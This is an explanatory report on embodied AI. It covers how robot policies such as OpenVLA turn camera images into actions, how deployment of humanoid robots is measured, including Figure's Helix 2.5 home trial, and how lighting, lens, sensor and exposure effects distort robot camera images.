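# Embodied AI outside the laboratory and the effect of distorted camera images on robots

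## What is embodied AI, and how does a camera image become a movement?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. A learned model uses data from the machine's sensors, mainly camera images, to select the next movement. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers also apply the term to agents that exist only in simulation. Much of the field's training and testing takes place in simulation.

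Conventional industrial robots work differently. An engineer fixes where each part will lie and programs a path, which the arm then repeats. The arm doesn't need a camera image because the parts always arrive in the same place. The difference is one of degree, though, since factory machines have long used sensors to correct their own motion. *Physical AI* describes a spectrum from fixed procedures with small local adjustments, such as an arm that grasps again when a part has shifted, to systems that must work out what to do from an instruction or a demonstration. The closer a robot is to the second end, the more its behaviour depends on its sensor readings at the moment it acts.

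Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) state in *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, that embodied AI is still deployed mainly in laboratories and that real-world distortions limit its application. An image distortion is anything that makes a recorded image differ from a clean image of the same scene, such as blur, noise or dirt on the lens. To judge the claim, one has to know how a robot turns a camera image into movement.

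### From the camera to the motors

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a cup on it, and someone types "pick up the cup". The robot moves according to its policy, a learned function that turns camera images and other inputs into its next movements. Much current research uses a kind of policy called a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a model trained on images and text. A VLA takes images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a VLA of the same name, which is a good example because its code and weights are public and later researchers have analyzed it in detail.

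A fixed camera photographs the whole table, and OpenVLA receives the picture at 224 by 224 pixels, a much lower resolution than a phone photo. Its developers also tried 384 by 384, which tripled the training time without improving performance. Many robots also have a wrist camera near the gripper for a close view of the last few centimetres of a reach. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed robot with four webcams, two of them on its wrists.

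The picture then enters an image encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the picture shows. OpenVLA's encoder produces 256 such lists per picture, according to Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each list corresponds to one patch in a 16 by 16 grid, and each patch is 14 pixels on a side. The encoder combines two encoders that work side by side. SigLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, mainly supplies information about what things are, and DINOv2 supplies finer spatial detail. The cup's identity and place remain implicit in the features. No stage produces an entry such as "cup, 30 centimetres ahead", so an observer cannot simply read off whether the model has located the cup.

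A language model cannot use these features as they stand, since it works on numerical codes for pieces of text. The projector, a small network of two layers, converts each patch's features into the same format as those codes. The language model, in OpenVLA's case Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then processes the patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, write the chain in three steps:

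- X = E(I): the encoder E turns the image I into features X.
- Z = φ(X): the projector φ converts the features into the language model's format.
- a = π(Z, T): the language model π combines them with the instruction T and produces the action a.

In this design, visual information reaches the motors only through X. If a distortion removes the edge of the cup from X, neither the projector nor the language model can recover it from the picture, although either may fill in what its training makes likely.

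The usual output is seven numbers for each step. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) lists them for OpenVLA: three changes of position (x, y and z), three changes of rotation (roll, pitch and yaw) and one value for the gripper, open or closed. As the hand approaches the cup, the first three numbers account for most of the movement. When the fingers surround the cup, the seventh number switches from open to closed, and the arm then lifts the cup according to the number for height.

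Language models produce tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA has to represent movements as tokens. It takes the range of each of the seven numbers in the training data, leaves out the most extreme 1 per cent at either end, and divides the rest into 256 equal bins. Each bin replaces one of the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. If the range along one axis ran from 2 centimetres backwards to 2 centimetres forwards per step, a bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. Many newer VLAs instead use an action head, a separate output network that produces the numbers directly. *SACQ* (2026) describes the same four-part layout of encoder, projector, language model and action head in two current models, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA-OFT, the revision of OpenVLA by Kim, Finn and Liang.

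A standard controller then converts the commanded shift of the hand into joint angles, and the motors turn until sensors in the joints measure those angles. Some policies skip this conversion. ALOHA's policy, for example, predicts target joint positions directly, and a controller inside each motor tracks them. Once the arm has moved, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

### The feedback loop

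Engineers call such a cycle a feedback loop, because the result of each movement informs the next one. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares its title with the Shanghai monograph, illustrates the loop's purpose with a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The robot cannot undo the attempt, which may have moved the cup. A new image gives the robot a chance to correct its next movement, provided that the image shows where the cup went and the policy has learned what to do from there.

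The robot runs two control loops at different speeds. The inner loop connects the joint sensors to the motors and does not use the camera. The outer loop uses the camera and the policy to set the arm's target. A blurred image does not affect the inner loop, so the arm still moves accurately to its target, but the target may be wrong.

### Learning from demonstrations

Policies of this kind learn mostly through imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task and the model learns to reproduce what they did. For ALOHA, a person moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand while two larger arms copy the motion, and a computer records the camera images and joint positions 50 times a second. Zhao and colleagues collected about ten minutes of demonstrations for a typical task, which gives about 30,000 pairs of sensor readings and human actions. OpenVLA was trained on a much larger set of 970,000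 demonstrations from many different robots, after its components had already learned from images and text. Users then usually fine-tune such a model, training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives its objective as minimising the average of ℓ(π(o), a) over all recorded moments, where o is what the sensors have reported so far, a is the demonstrator's action, π(o) is the action the policy chooses, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the two actions diverge. The formula has no term for the objects involved or for whether the task succeeded. Because training rewards only resemblance to the demonstrator, a policy can learn to rely on any image feature that predicts the demonstrator's next action, even by coincidence. When Kim and colleagues ran their model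 on an ALOHA robot with several cameras, they observed that policies could rely on such coincidental cues and neglect the typed instruction.

This makes the policy dependent on images like those in its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. New furniture, another brand of cup and a smeared lens all cause one. According to Fu and colleagues, curated robot datasets largely lack sensor noise, motion blur and weather effects, so a distorted image is likely to be a distribution shift for most policies.

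A policy's own errors can also cause a shift. If the hand drifts a centimetre to the left of any path a demonstrator took, the camera shows a view that is not in the training data. The next prediction is less reliable, and the hand drifts further. Zhao and colleagues call this compounding error and treat it as a major shortcoming of behavioural cloning. Skilled demonstrators seldom make the mistakes a robot would need to recover from, so recordings of recovery are scarce.

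### Action chunks

A common way to reduce compounding error is to have the policy predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, instead of a single step. With chunks of k steps, the policy makes one decision instead of k, so errors have fewer chances to build on one another. Chunks also save time. The original OpenVLA computes the seven numbers for each step one after another, which takes a third of a second per step on a data-centre processor. A chunk of eight steps would therefore take 56 passes through the language model's decoder, but the revised version by Kim and colleagues computes all 56 numbers in a single pass.

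The drawback of chunks is that the robot acts on old information. As *Autoregressive Action Sequence Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) notes, the world has changed after the first movement of a chunk, but the policy gets no information about the change until the next prediction. A chunk of 25 steps lasts one second on a robot that moves 25 times a second. If someone nudges the cup during that second, a robot that executes the whole chunk will reach for where the cup used to be.

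Designers therefore often compromise by having the robot execute only the first part of a chunk, discard the rest and predict again from a new image, as *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes. Zhao and colleagues go further and query the policy at every step, then average the overlapping predictions for the same moment. If a robot executes long chunks in full, one distorted image can steer it for a second or more. Predicting at every step gives that image less weight but exposes the robot to every distorted image that follows.

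### How researchers measure success

The standard measure of a robot's performance is the success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the whole task. The success rate ignores partial progress, so a robot that lifts a cup and drops it an inch from the shelf scores zero, the same as one that never moves. Some researchers therefore also report task progress, which gives partial credit for completed stages. To measure the effect of a distortion, researchers compare the success rate on distorted images with the rate on undistorted images, known as the clean condition. Some papers report the drop in percentage points and others as a share of the clean rate, so a fall from 80 to 40 per cent may appear as a loss of 40 percentage points or of half.

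Most of these comparisons take place in simulation, and many use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots learn new skills one after another without losing earlier ones. VLA researchers generally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten: Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which object the robot must pick up, Goal varies what it must do with the same objects, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) requires several actions in sequence. The simulator counts an attempt as a success when all of the task's conditions are true, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open". A policy usually attempts each task 50 times, or 500 attempts per suite, and Fu and colleagues follow this procedure. A later extension, LIBERO-Plus, adds controlled changes to the scenes and images.

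A simulated test is cheap and repeatable. The program can return the cup to exactly the same spot and run the attempt again with one change to the image. But the camera picture is a computer rendering, and the cup obeys simplified physics. Even simulations reconstructed from real scenes do not yet look identical to reality, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026).

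A hardware test uses a physical robot with real cameras, friction and delays. A person usually puts the objects back after each attempt and records whether it succeeded, which is slow and makes the score depend partly on human judgement. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically run only 20 to 30 attempts when they compare policies. For a success rate p over n independent attempts, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 50 per cent, that is about 31 percentage points either way for 10 attempts, 22 for 20, 10 for 100 and 4 for 500, the number in a LIBERO suite. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example with 20 attempts per policy in which one policy led by 18 points, yet the chance that it was actually worse still exceeded one in ten. Small differences between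 hardware results are therefore weak evidence, but even a short series of attempts is enough to detect a drop from near-perfect to near-zero success.

The distortion in a "hardware" test can also come from either software or physical changes. In tests on a physical arm, Lee and colleagues used software to add blur and fog to the camera stream in some trials, and switched off the lights or covered a camera in others. Software repeats the same distortion exactly in each trial. Darkness and a covered lens are closer to what a robot would meet in a kitchen or a warehouse, but the experimenters still chose the disturbance, and the robot did a few tabletop tasks for which they had trained it.

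## How much embodied AI works outside laboratories, and what holds the rest back?

Embodied AI already exists outside laboratories. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and makers of humanoid robots have shipped tens of thousands of machines. How much useful work it does there is less clear. A shipped robot may go to a university, and a robot in paid work may repeat a rehearsed routine or do a real job while a person steers it from another room. So even if most shipped robots are outside laboratories, robots that work on their own could still be mostly inside them.

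### Who buys humanoid robots

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first three quarters to over 38,000. An estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter is plausible, but Counterpoint's figure is only a lower bound, so it doesn't confirm that estimate.

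Other counts differ a good deal. For the first half of the year, the research firm Smart Analytics Global put shipments at 19,100, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic), and the research firm IDC put them at nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give much higher numbers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites an alliance that claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a committee that claims over 40,000. The research firms disagree even about single companies. Counterpoint credits AGIBOT, the largest maker, with 9,700 robots, while Smart Analytics Global credits it with 8,400. Definitions may explain part of the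 spread, since Counterpoint's review of humanoid makers also covers two-armed machines on wheels.

Counterpoint attributes more than 60 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Service and guidance, which includes robots in shops, accounted for 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent, and warehousing and logistics for 5 per cent. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. By comparison, companies installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

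Many of the other humanoids outside the laboratory don't do what embodied AI is supposed to do. A person typically controls a robot used for data production, because its owner wants recorded demonstrations similar to those Zhao and colleagues made with ALOHA. A dancing robot can follow a fixed choreography and may not need its camera at all.

TechNode (2026) reports a very different split, with industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent of shipments. The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire out for shows, a common use of AGIBOT's small X2 in China. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网, so the split may differ in the next count.

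### Paid work in factories and warehouses

Far fewer humanoids are working than have been shipped. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand actually work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Zhou's estimate is rough, since his total is well above the 13,000 shipments that Fortune (2026) attributes to the research firm Omdia for the same year.

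Company accounts are firmer evidence. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker with a long commercial record, listed on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. In the first half of the year, it sold no robots and had revenue of $174,362. Nexithon Technologies lists nine facilities that have committed to Agility's robots, but only one deployment that a customer has confirmed. It counts three robots at Agility's flagship customer. A related party has also ordered 1,000 robots from Agility for $300 million, with deliveries from 2027.

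During a ten-month pilot in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure, fetched sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Even if BMW used only one robot, it cannot have worked the daily ten-hour shifts described by Sacra, an investment research company, because 1,250 hours fill only 125 such shifts and ten months contain more than 200 working days. The pilot shows that a humanoid can do repetitive work on a real production line, though BMW prepared the space for it by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the plant's 5G coverage.

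Counterpoint reports that the Chinese maker AGIBOT has groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Another Chinese maker, UBTECH, has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. With these robots, Zhou's figure of "low thousands" may soon be out of date. But shipment targets do not measure how many hours a robot works or how often a person has to help it.

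### Homes and the Helix 2.5 trial

Homes lag behind factories. The best-known product is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X that costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. According to Salvador, 1X promised the first American deliveries for 2026 and says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise tasks the robot has not learned. However, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reports in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls NEO. When NEO does a chore this way, a person interprets the camera images.

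Figure has tested whether its robots can do without such help in homes they have never entered. In September 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The robots, running the Helix 2.5 model, had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make a bed.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) reports that Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the chores. An AI model checked for overlaps and people reviewed the result. However, the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, and each chore had its own fine-tuned version of Helix 2.5, which stayed fixed across all the homes. Figure's term "zero-shot" therefore refers to new rooms and objects, not new chores.

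Figure compared two policies with the same architecture and the same training data for the chores. One started from random weights, while the other had first been trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Each policy attempted each chore 140 times.

| Chore | Condition for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
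| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9 per cent, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3 per cent. Under the strict scoring, a robot failed if it folded a towel but left it outside the basket, or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

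The comparison between the two policies is good evidence even though Figure tested its own product, because easy homes or generous time limits would have helped both policies. The gap of 48 percentage points is also far too large to be due to chance. The margin of error on 56 per cent is about 5 points, or somewhat more because many attempts took place in the same homes.

The 56 per cent result is less reliable as a forecast of how the robot would do in a customer's home, because Figure chose the homes, chores and objects, and its staff set up each attempt. Adcock published four hours of video, which is unusually a lot, but it cannot show every attempt. In one demonstration the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At that pace the 87 successful towel attempts alone would last over seven hours. Even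 so, the trial is a clear improvement on the usual demonstration. When Figure showed an earlier model emptying and refilling a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, The Decoder pointed out that the company gave neither an error rate nor the number of attempts.

All-or-nothing scoring also gives long chores lower scores than their individual steps would get. If a robot has the same independent chance p of dealing with each of 14 toys, it clears them all with probability p¹⁴, so a success rate of 40 per cent implies a p of about 0.94. The same calculation for four towels gives about 0.89 per towel. Each toy was therefore probably easier than each towel, even though the toys had the lowest score in the table.

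Competitors were unimpressed, as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who helped to create ALOHA and now runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, stressed the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, the ability to cope with new places and objects. Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, took the results as proof that imitation learning does not generalise at all. No robot in this trial met his standard, which is that a system must work in a new place every time, but his conclusion goes too far, because a policy that had learned nothing transferable would not have made 94 beds in unfamiliar bedrooms. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because a household with small children and glassware can't do much with a robot that fails nearly half the time.

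Zhao's own company, Sunday, reports a much higher success rate for laundry. Its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent. At that rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96 per cent of the time. But 极客公园 warns against comparing the two trials directly, because Sunday scored single garments, while Figure required four towels in a row and all of them in the basket.

There are few closer comparisons. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced a VLA that the company tested in new homes. The company called generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. *Robot Utility Models* (2024), by Etukuru and colleagues at New York University, reported an average success rate of 90 per cent in new environments. Each policy performed one short skill, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag, and a second model checked the result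 and could trigger another attempt. Figure's result suggests how much of this success remains when a robot has to complete many steps in sequence while walking around a room.

### Roads, pavements and the meaning of "embodied AI"

Some embodied AI is already in everyday use outside laboratories. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered the public driverless rides since 2020. In spring 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in cities including Phoenix and San Francisco. Starship Technologies' small six-wheeled pavement robots had made more than eight million deliveries by 2025. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, far more than the 4,000 humanoids.

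Whether this refutes the claim depends on what counts as embodied AI. Robotaxis qualify under the broad definition because they use learned models to interpret their surroundings and move through the physical world. By that definition, the claim is out of date for roads. Robotaxis also operate largely without remote help: Waymo's cars can request help from staff in interpreting a confusing scene, but they drive themselves.

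Amazon's robots are a weaker counterexample. Many of them are low, flat machines that carry shelves across a floor closed to people and navigate by markers on the ground. They have cameras, but engineers have cleared the scene of almost everything a learned policy would need to interpret. The federation's count of five million industrial robots is also weak evidence, because it does not separate robots that use learned policies from those that follow programmed paths.

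Li and colleagues' statement is wrong for vehicles, but it is reasonable on a narrower definition of embodied AI, limited to robots that handle varied objects with a learned policy. Such robots are used outside laboratories, but mostly in pilots, training centres and company trials.

Robotaxis also provide only limited evidence about how bad images affect a robot arm. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and they operate in areas the company has mapped. A car that cannot see well can often avoid a collision by slowing down and leaving more room, but a gripper has to touch an object in exactly the right place, often guided by cameras alone.

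### Explanations for slow deployment

Of the obstacles to wider use, unfamiliar objects and layouts have the strongest evidence behind them. In Figure's comparison, which kept the homes, robots and chore training data the same, prior learning from human behaviour raised success from 8 to 56 per cent. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had needed data from the place where it was to work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single site with half as much chore data, according to 爱范儿. Figure expects further gains from more data. 极客公园 reports that the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement fell each of the three times Figure doubled the size of Index. But prediction error does not directly measure failure at chores, and nobody yet knows whether the same method will raise success from 56 to 95 per cent.

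A new home changes the robot's camera images as well as the furniture, which complicates this explanation. The windows are in different places and the lamps give light of a different colour. If a policy fails there, unfamiliar objects and poor images may both have contributed.

Limited dexterity is a common and plausible explanation. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's hands, which sense touch and control their force, and argues that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. If so, the problem is more in controlling the hands than in building them. Figure's results only partly fit the dexterity explanation. Robots have long struggled with cloth because it changes shape, yet Helix 2.5 did better with towels and bedding than with toys, probably because the toy task involved so many separate objects. Its trial did not include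 anything as fragile as a wine glass.

Factories care more about reliability over a full shift. At the pace of the BMW pilot, a robot handles 720 parts in ten hours. If it succeeds with 99 per cent of them, it still fails about seven times per shift, and each failure may stop the line or require a worker to intervene. Limiting this to one failure requires a success rate of about 99.9 per cent. The hardware also has to last, and Sacra lists the reliability of the forearm and wrist among the lessons from Spartanburg. In *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026), AGIBOT says that a working laboratory prototype, mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". These problems have little to do with camera images.

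Speed matters because someone pays for the robot's time. Spending more than five minutes on four towels would be acceptable in an empty house but not in a hotel laundry. Battery life seems less important. NEO's maker gives a figure of about four hours (Mchunu, 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)*), well short of a shift, but the ten-hour shifts at BMW show that a factory can organise work around charging.

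Cost is a more serious obstacle, and the purchase price is only part of it. Agility's large order works out at $300,000 per robot, though the sum may include services. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted by Puresource News, calls humanoids expensive to produce, fragile and dependent on highly structured environments. Salvador adds the cost of supervision, maintenance and the time people spend correcting failures. A robot that fails often is expensive to run even if its purchase price is low, so part of the cost problem comes from poor reliability. Entertainment firms can afford humanoids that factories cannot yet justify, presumably because audiences will pay to watch a robot even if it does little useful work.

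Safety approval also slows deployment, because a company has to show that a heavy machine will not hurt the people around it. BMW's barriers reduce this risk by keeping workers and the robot apart, but that does not work in a living room.

Li and colleagues suggest that poor images hold robots back, and researchers who distort camera images on purpose do measure large losses in task success. Companies that describe their own difficulties, however, talk mostly about new surroundings, hands and reliability. Images may matter less in practice, or companies may so far have kept their robots in good light. A frequent complaint about Figure's earlier demonstrations was that they always took place in a well-lit show home, and Li Yuan, who wrote the report for 极客公园, thought that the 30 new homes still looked like well-lit show homes. Park lists lighting among the conditions that varied between them,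 but a count of completed chores doesn't show how many of the 183 failures began with a bad picture. To find out, Figure would have to repeat the trial in the same homes with the same toys and towels, and change only the image, for instance by drawing the curtains or leaving a fingerprint on the lens.

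## What spoils a robot's camera image outside the laboratory?

Each stage in forming a camera image can add faults. Closed curtains dim the scene, for example, and a fingerprint on the lens blurs the picture. Light from a window or lamp strikes an object, and some of it travels through the air to the camera. The lens focuses this light on the sensor, which measures it pixel by pixel. The camera's electronics then adjust brightness and colour, compress the picture and send it to the computer that runs the policy. Later stages cannot restore detail that an earlier one has lost, and they can make a fault worse. For example, a camera that brightens a dark picture also brightens its noise.

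### Light and air

Researchers test lighting changes along with camera faults because both change the pixel values the policy receives for the same object. Even a perfect camera would record shadows, since they are part of the scene. Diffuse ceiling lights cast soft shadows, while sunlight through a window casts shadows with hard edges, which move over the day and can look like the edges of objects. The robot's arm also casts a shadow whenever it passes between the lamp and the table.

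Glare occurs when a glossy surface reflects a lamp or window straight into the lens. The reflection hides any pattern or edge beneath it. Its position depends on the angles between the light, surface and camera, so it slides across the table in a wrist camera's image as the arm moves.

Fog, smoke, steam and dust scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light into it. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022), which introduced artificial distortions that take account of distance, uses the standard optical model for this:

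I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

Haze dims the light from an object and adds its own brightness to the camera image, and both effects increase with distance and with the thickness of the haze. For example, a person can see for roughly 100 metres in a fog with an attenuation coefficient (β) of 0.04 per metre. If a dark box in this fog has a brightness of 50 and the fog has a brightness of 200, about 14 per cent of the box's light reaches a camera 50 metres away. The camera records a brightness of about 180, so the box almost disappears. At half a metre, 98 per cent of the light gets through and the camera records 53.

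Ordinary fog is therefore a problem for a car or a delivery robot but hardly for a robot arm at a table. The attenuation coefficient β would have to be about 1.4 per metre to remove half of the light from an object half a metre away, and a person could then see less than three metres. Weather doesn't produce fog that thick, though steam from a pan or a cloud of sawdust might be that thick for a moment.

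### The lens

A lens brings only one distance into perfect focus, and any point nearer or farther away spreads into a small disc. This is a problem for a wrist camera, whose distance from a cup can shrink from half a metre to a few centimetres in a single reach. A fixed-focus lens cannot be sharp at both distances. Autofocus can follow the change, but the image may blur while the lens searches for focus. According to Li and colleagues, faults such as slight defocus or shaking could make a robot fail at a pick-and-place task it had managed in the laboratory.

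Dust, grease and water on the lens are too close to be in focus, so they usually appear as soft patches or a general haze. Grease also spreads light from bright sources across the picture, so a smeared lens may seem harmless until the robot turns towards a window. A water drop also bends light, which displaces or distorts the part of the scene behind it.

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults such as a spot on the lens from obstacles in the scene. A robot can move its camera to see around a box that hides a cup, but a spot on the lens covers the same part of the image wherever the robot goes, until someone wipes it off. A wrist camera can at least move so that the cup appears in a clean part of the image, which a fixed camera cannot do.

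### The sensor

A sensor needs time to collect light. If the object or the camera moves during this exposure, each point leaves a streak whose length in pixels is about:

blur ≈ f·v·t / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, v the object's sideways speed relative to the camera, t the exposure time and Z the distance. With f = 600 pixels and Z = 0.4 metres, one millimetre on the object covers 1.5 pixels. At 0.5 metres per second, the object moves 5 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure and leaves a streak of 7.5 pixels. A 40-millisecond exposure lengthens the streak to 30 pixels. If software shrinks the image from 640 pixels wide to the 224 pixels that OpenVLA uses, the longer streak still covers about 10 pixels, most of the width of one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches.

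What blurs depends on where the camera is. A fixed camera blurs the moving arm and leaves the table sharp. When the camera is on the wrist, the table blurs, but the gripper stays sharp because it moves with the camera. This blur grows as the camera gets closer to the table, unless the arm slows down in proportion. *FingerViP* (2026), which describes a robot hand with cameras in its fingertips, calls blur unavoidable during manipulation. Its developers removed a few badly blurred demonstrations before training, which is sensible but makes the training images cleaner than those the robot will receive in use.

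Many sensors also read their rows one after another, which distorts objects that move across the image. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds, the object in the example shifts 15 pixels between the top row and the bottom row, so an upright bottle appears to lean.

Noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, whose number varies by chance. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, or a variation of 1 per cent. With 11.5 times less light, it collects about 870 photons and the ratio falls to about 29. The camera's electronics add further noise, which matters most in the darkest parts of the image.

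Bright light can exceed the highest value a pixel can record. In an ordinary 8-bit picture, every value above that limit becomes 255, a fault called clipping. A white plate in sunlight may then merge with the white cloth beneath it, and darkening the picture afterwards won't separate them. A dead pixel, which has the same value whatever the light, is less serious because it is one of 307,200 in a 640 by 480 picture, and shrinking the picture averages out most of its effect.

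### Automatic exposure and white balance

Most cameras use automatic exposure to keep pictures from becoming too dark or too bright. The camera measures the average brightness of recent pictures, often with extra weight on the centre, and compares it with a target. If the pictures are too dark, it lengthens the exposure time, raises the gain (the electronic amplification of the signal) or does both, and repeats this until the brightness settles.

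Camera equalisation can offset a large change in room light. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, reports that when the light on a robot's table fell 11.5-fold, the average brightness of the fixed camera's images fell by only 3 per cent. Measurements of the room light would therefore have been a poor guide to the brightness of the images the policy received.

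Brightness is only one property of a picture, however, and the camera cannot create the missing photons. A longer exposure collects more of them but lengthens the blur. Gain amplifies signal and noise alike, so it leaves their ratio no better. The moving object from the earlier example illustrates the choice. Suppose that a 10-millisecond exposure gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 in normal light, and that the light then falls 11.5-fold:

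| Setting | Exposure | Gain | Motion blur | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 10 ms | 1× | 7.5 pixels | 100 |
| Low light, more gain | 10 ms | 11.5× | 7.5 pixels | 29 |
| Low light, some of both | 33 ms | 3.5× | 25 pixels | 54 |
| Low light, longer exposure | 115 ms | 1× | 86 pixels | 100 |

All four pictures have the same average brightness. At 30 pictures a second, a camera can expose each one for at most 33 milliseconds, so an exposure of 115 milliseconds would cut the rate to fewer than nine a second. Some webcams have a setting that allows this, and the robot then receives fewer and blurrier pictures. A wider lens opening would let in more light but narrow the range of distances in focus, and most webcams have a fixed opening.

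Both noise and blur affect robots in practice. *Generic Camera Attribute Control using Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes a moving robot whose pictures in the dark were noisy because the automatic control chose a high gain, and blurred because the exposure was long. In an outdoor test the pictures were so poor that ORB-SLAM, a program that works out a robot's position from camera images, failed to start. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) notes that most robot systems rely on the camera's built-in control or on an exposure time set by hand.

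The damage from low light is not always visible. Cowling found no sign of added motion blur in low light but could not assess noise, because video compression had removed most of the fine grain from the recordings. Other cameras may not perform as well. In a robot-arm test in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), repairing the image made a decisive difference in only two settings, one of which was a dim room, so the dimness evidently affected the images the policy received.

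Automatic exposure can also spoil the image when the room light stays the same. If the arm carries a white box in front of the camera, the average brightness rises, and the camera darkens everything else. A cup in front of a sunny window can turn into a silhouette for the same reason. Since the adjustment takes several frames, a robot that turns from a dark cupboard to a bright kitchen may start its next movement with badly exposed images.

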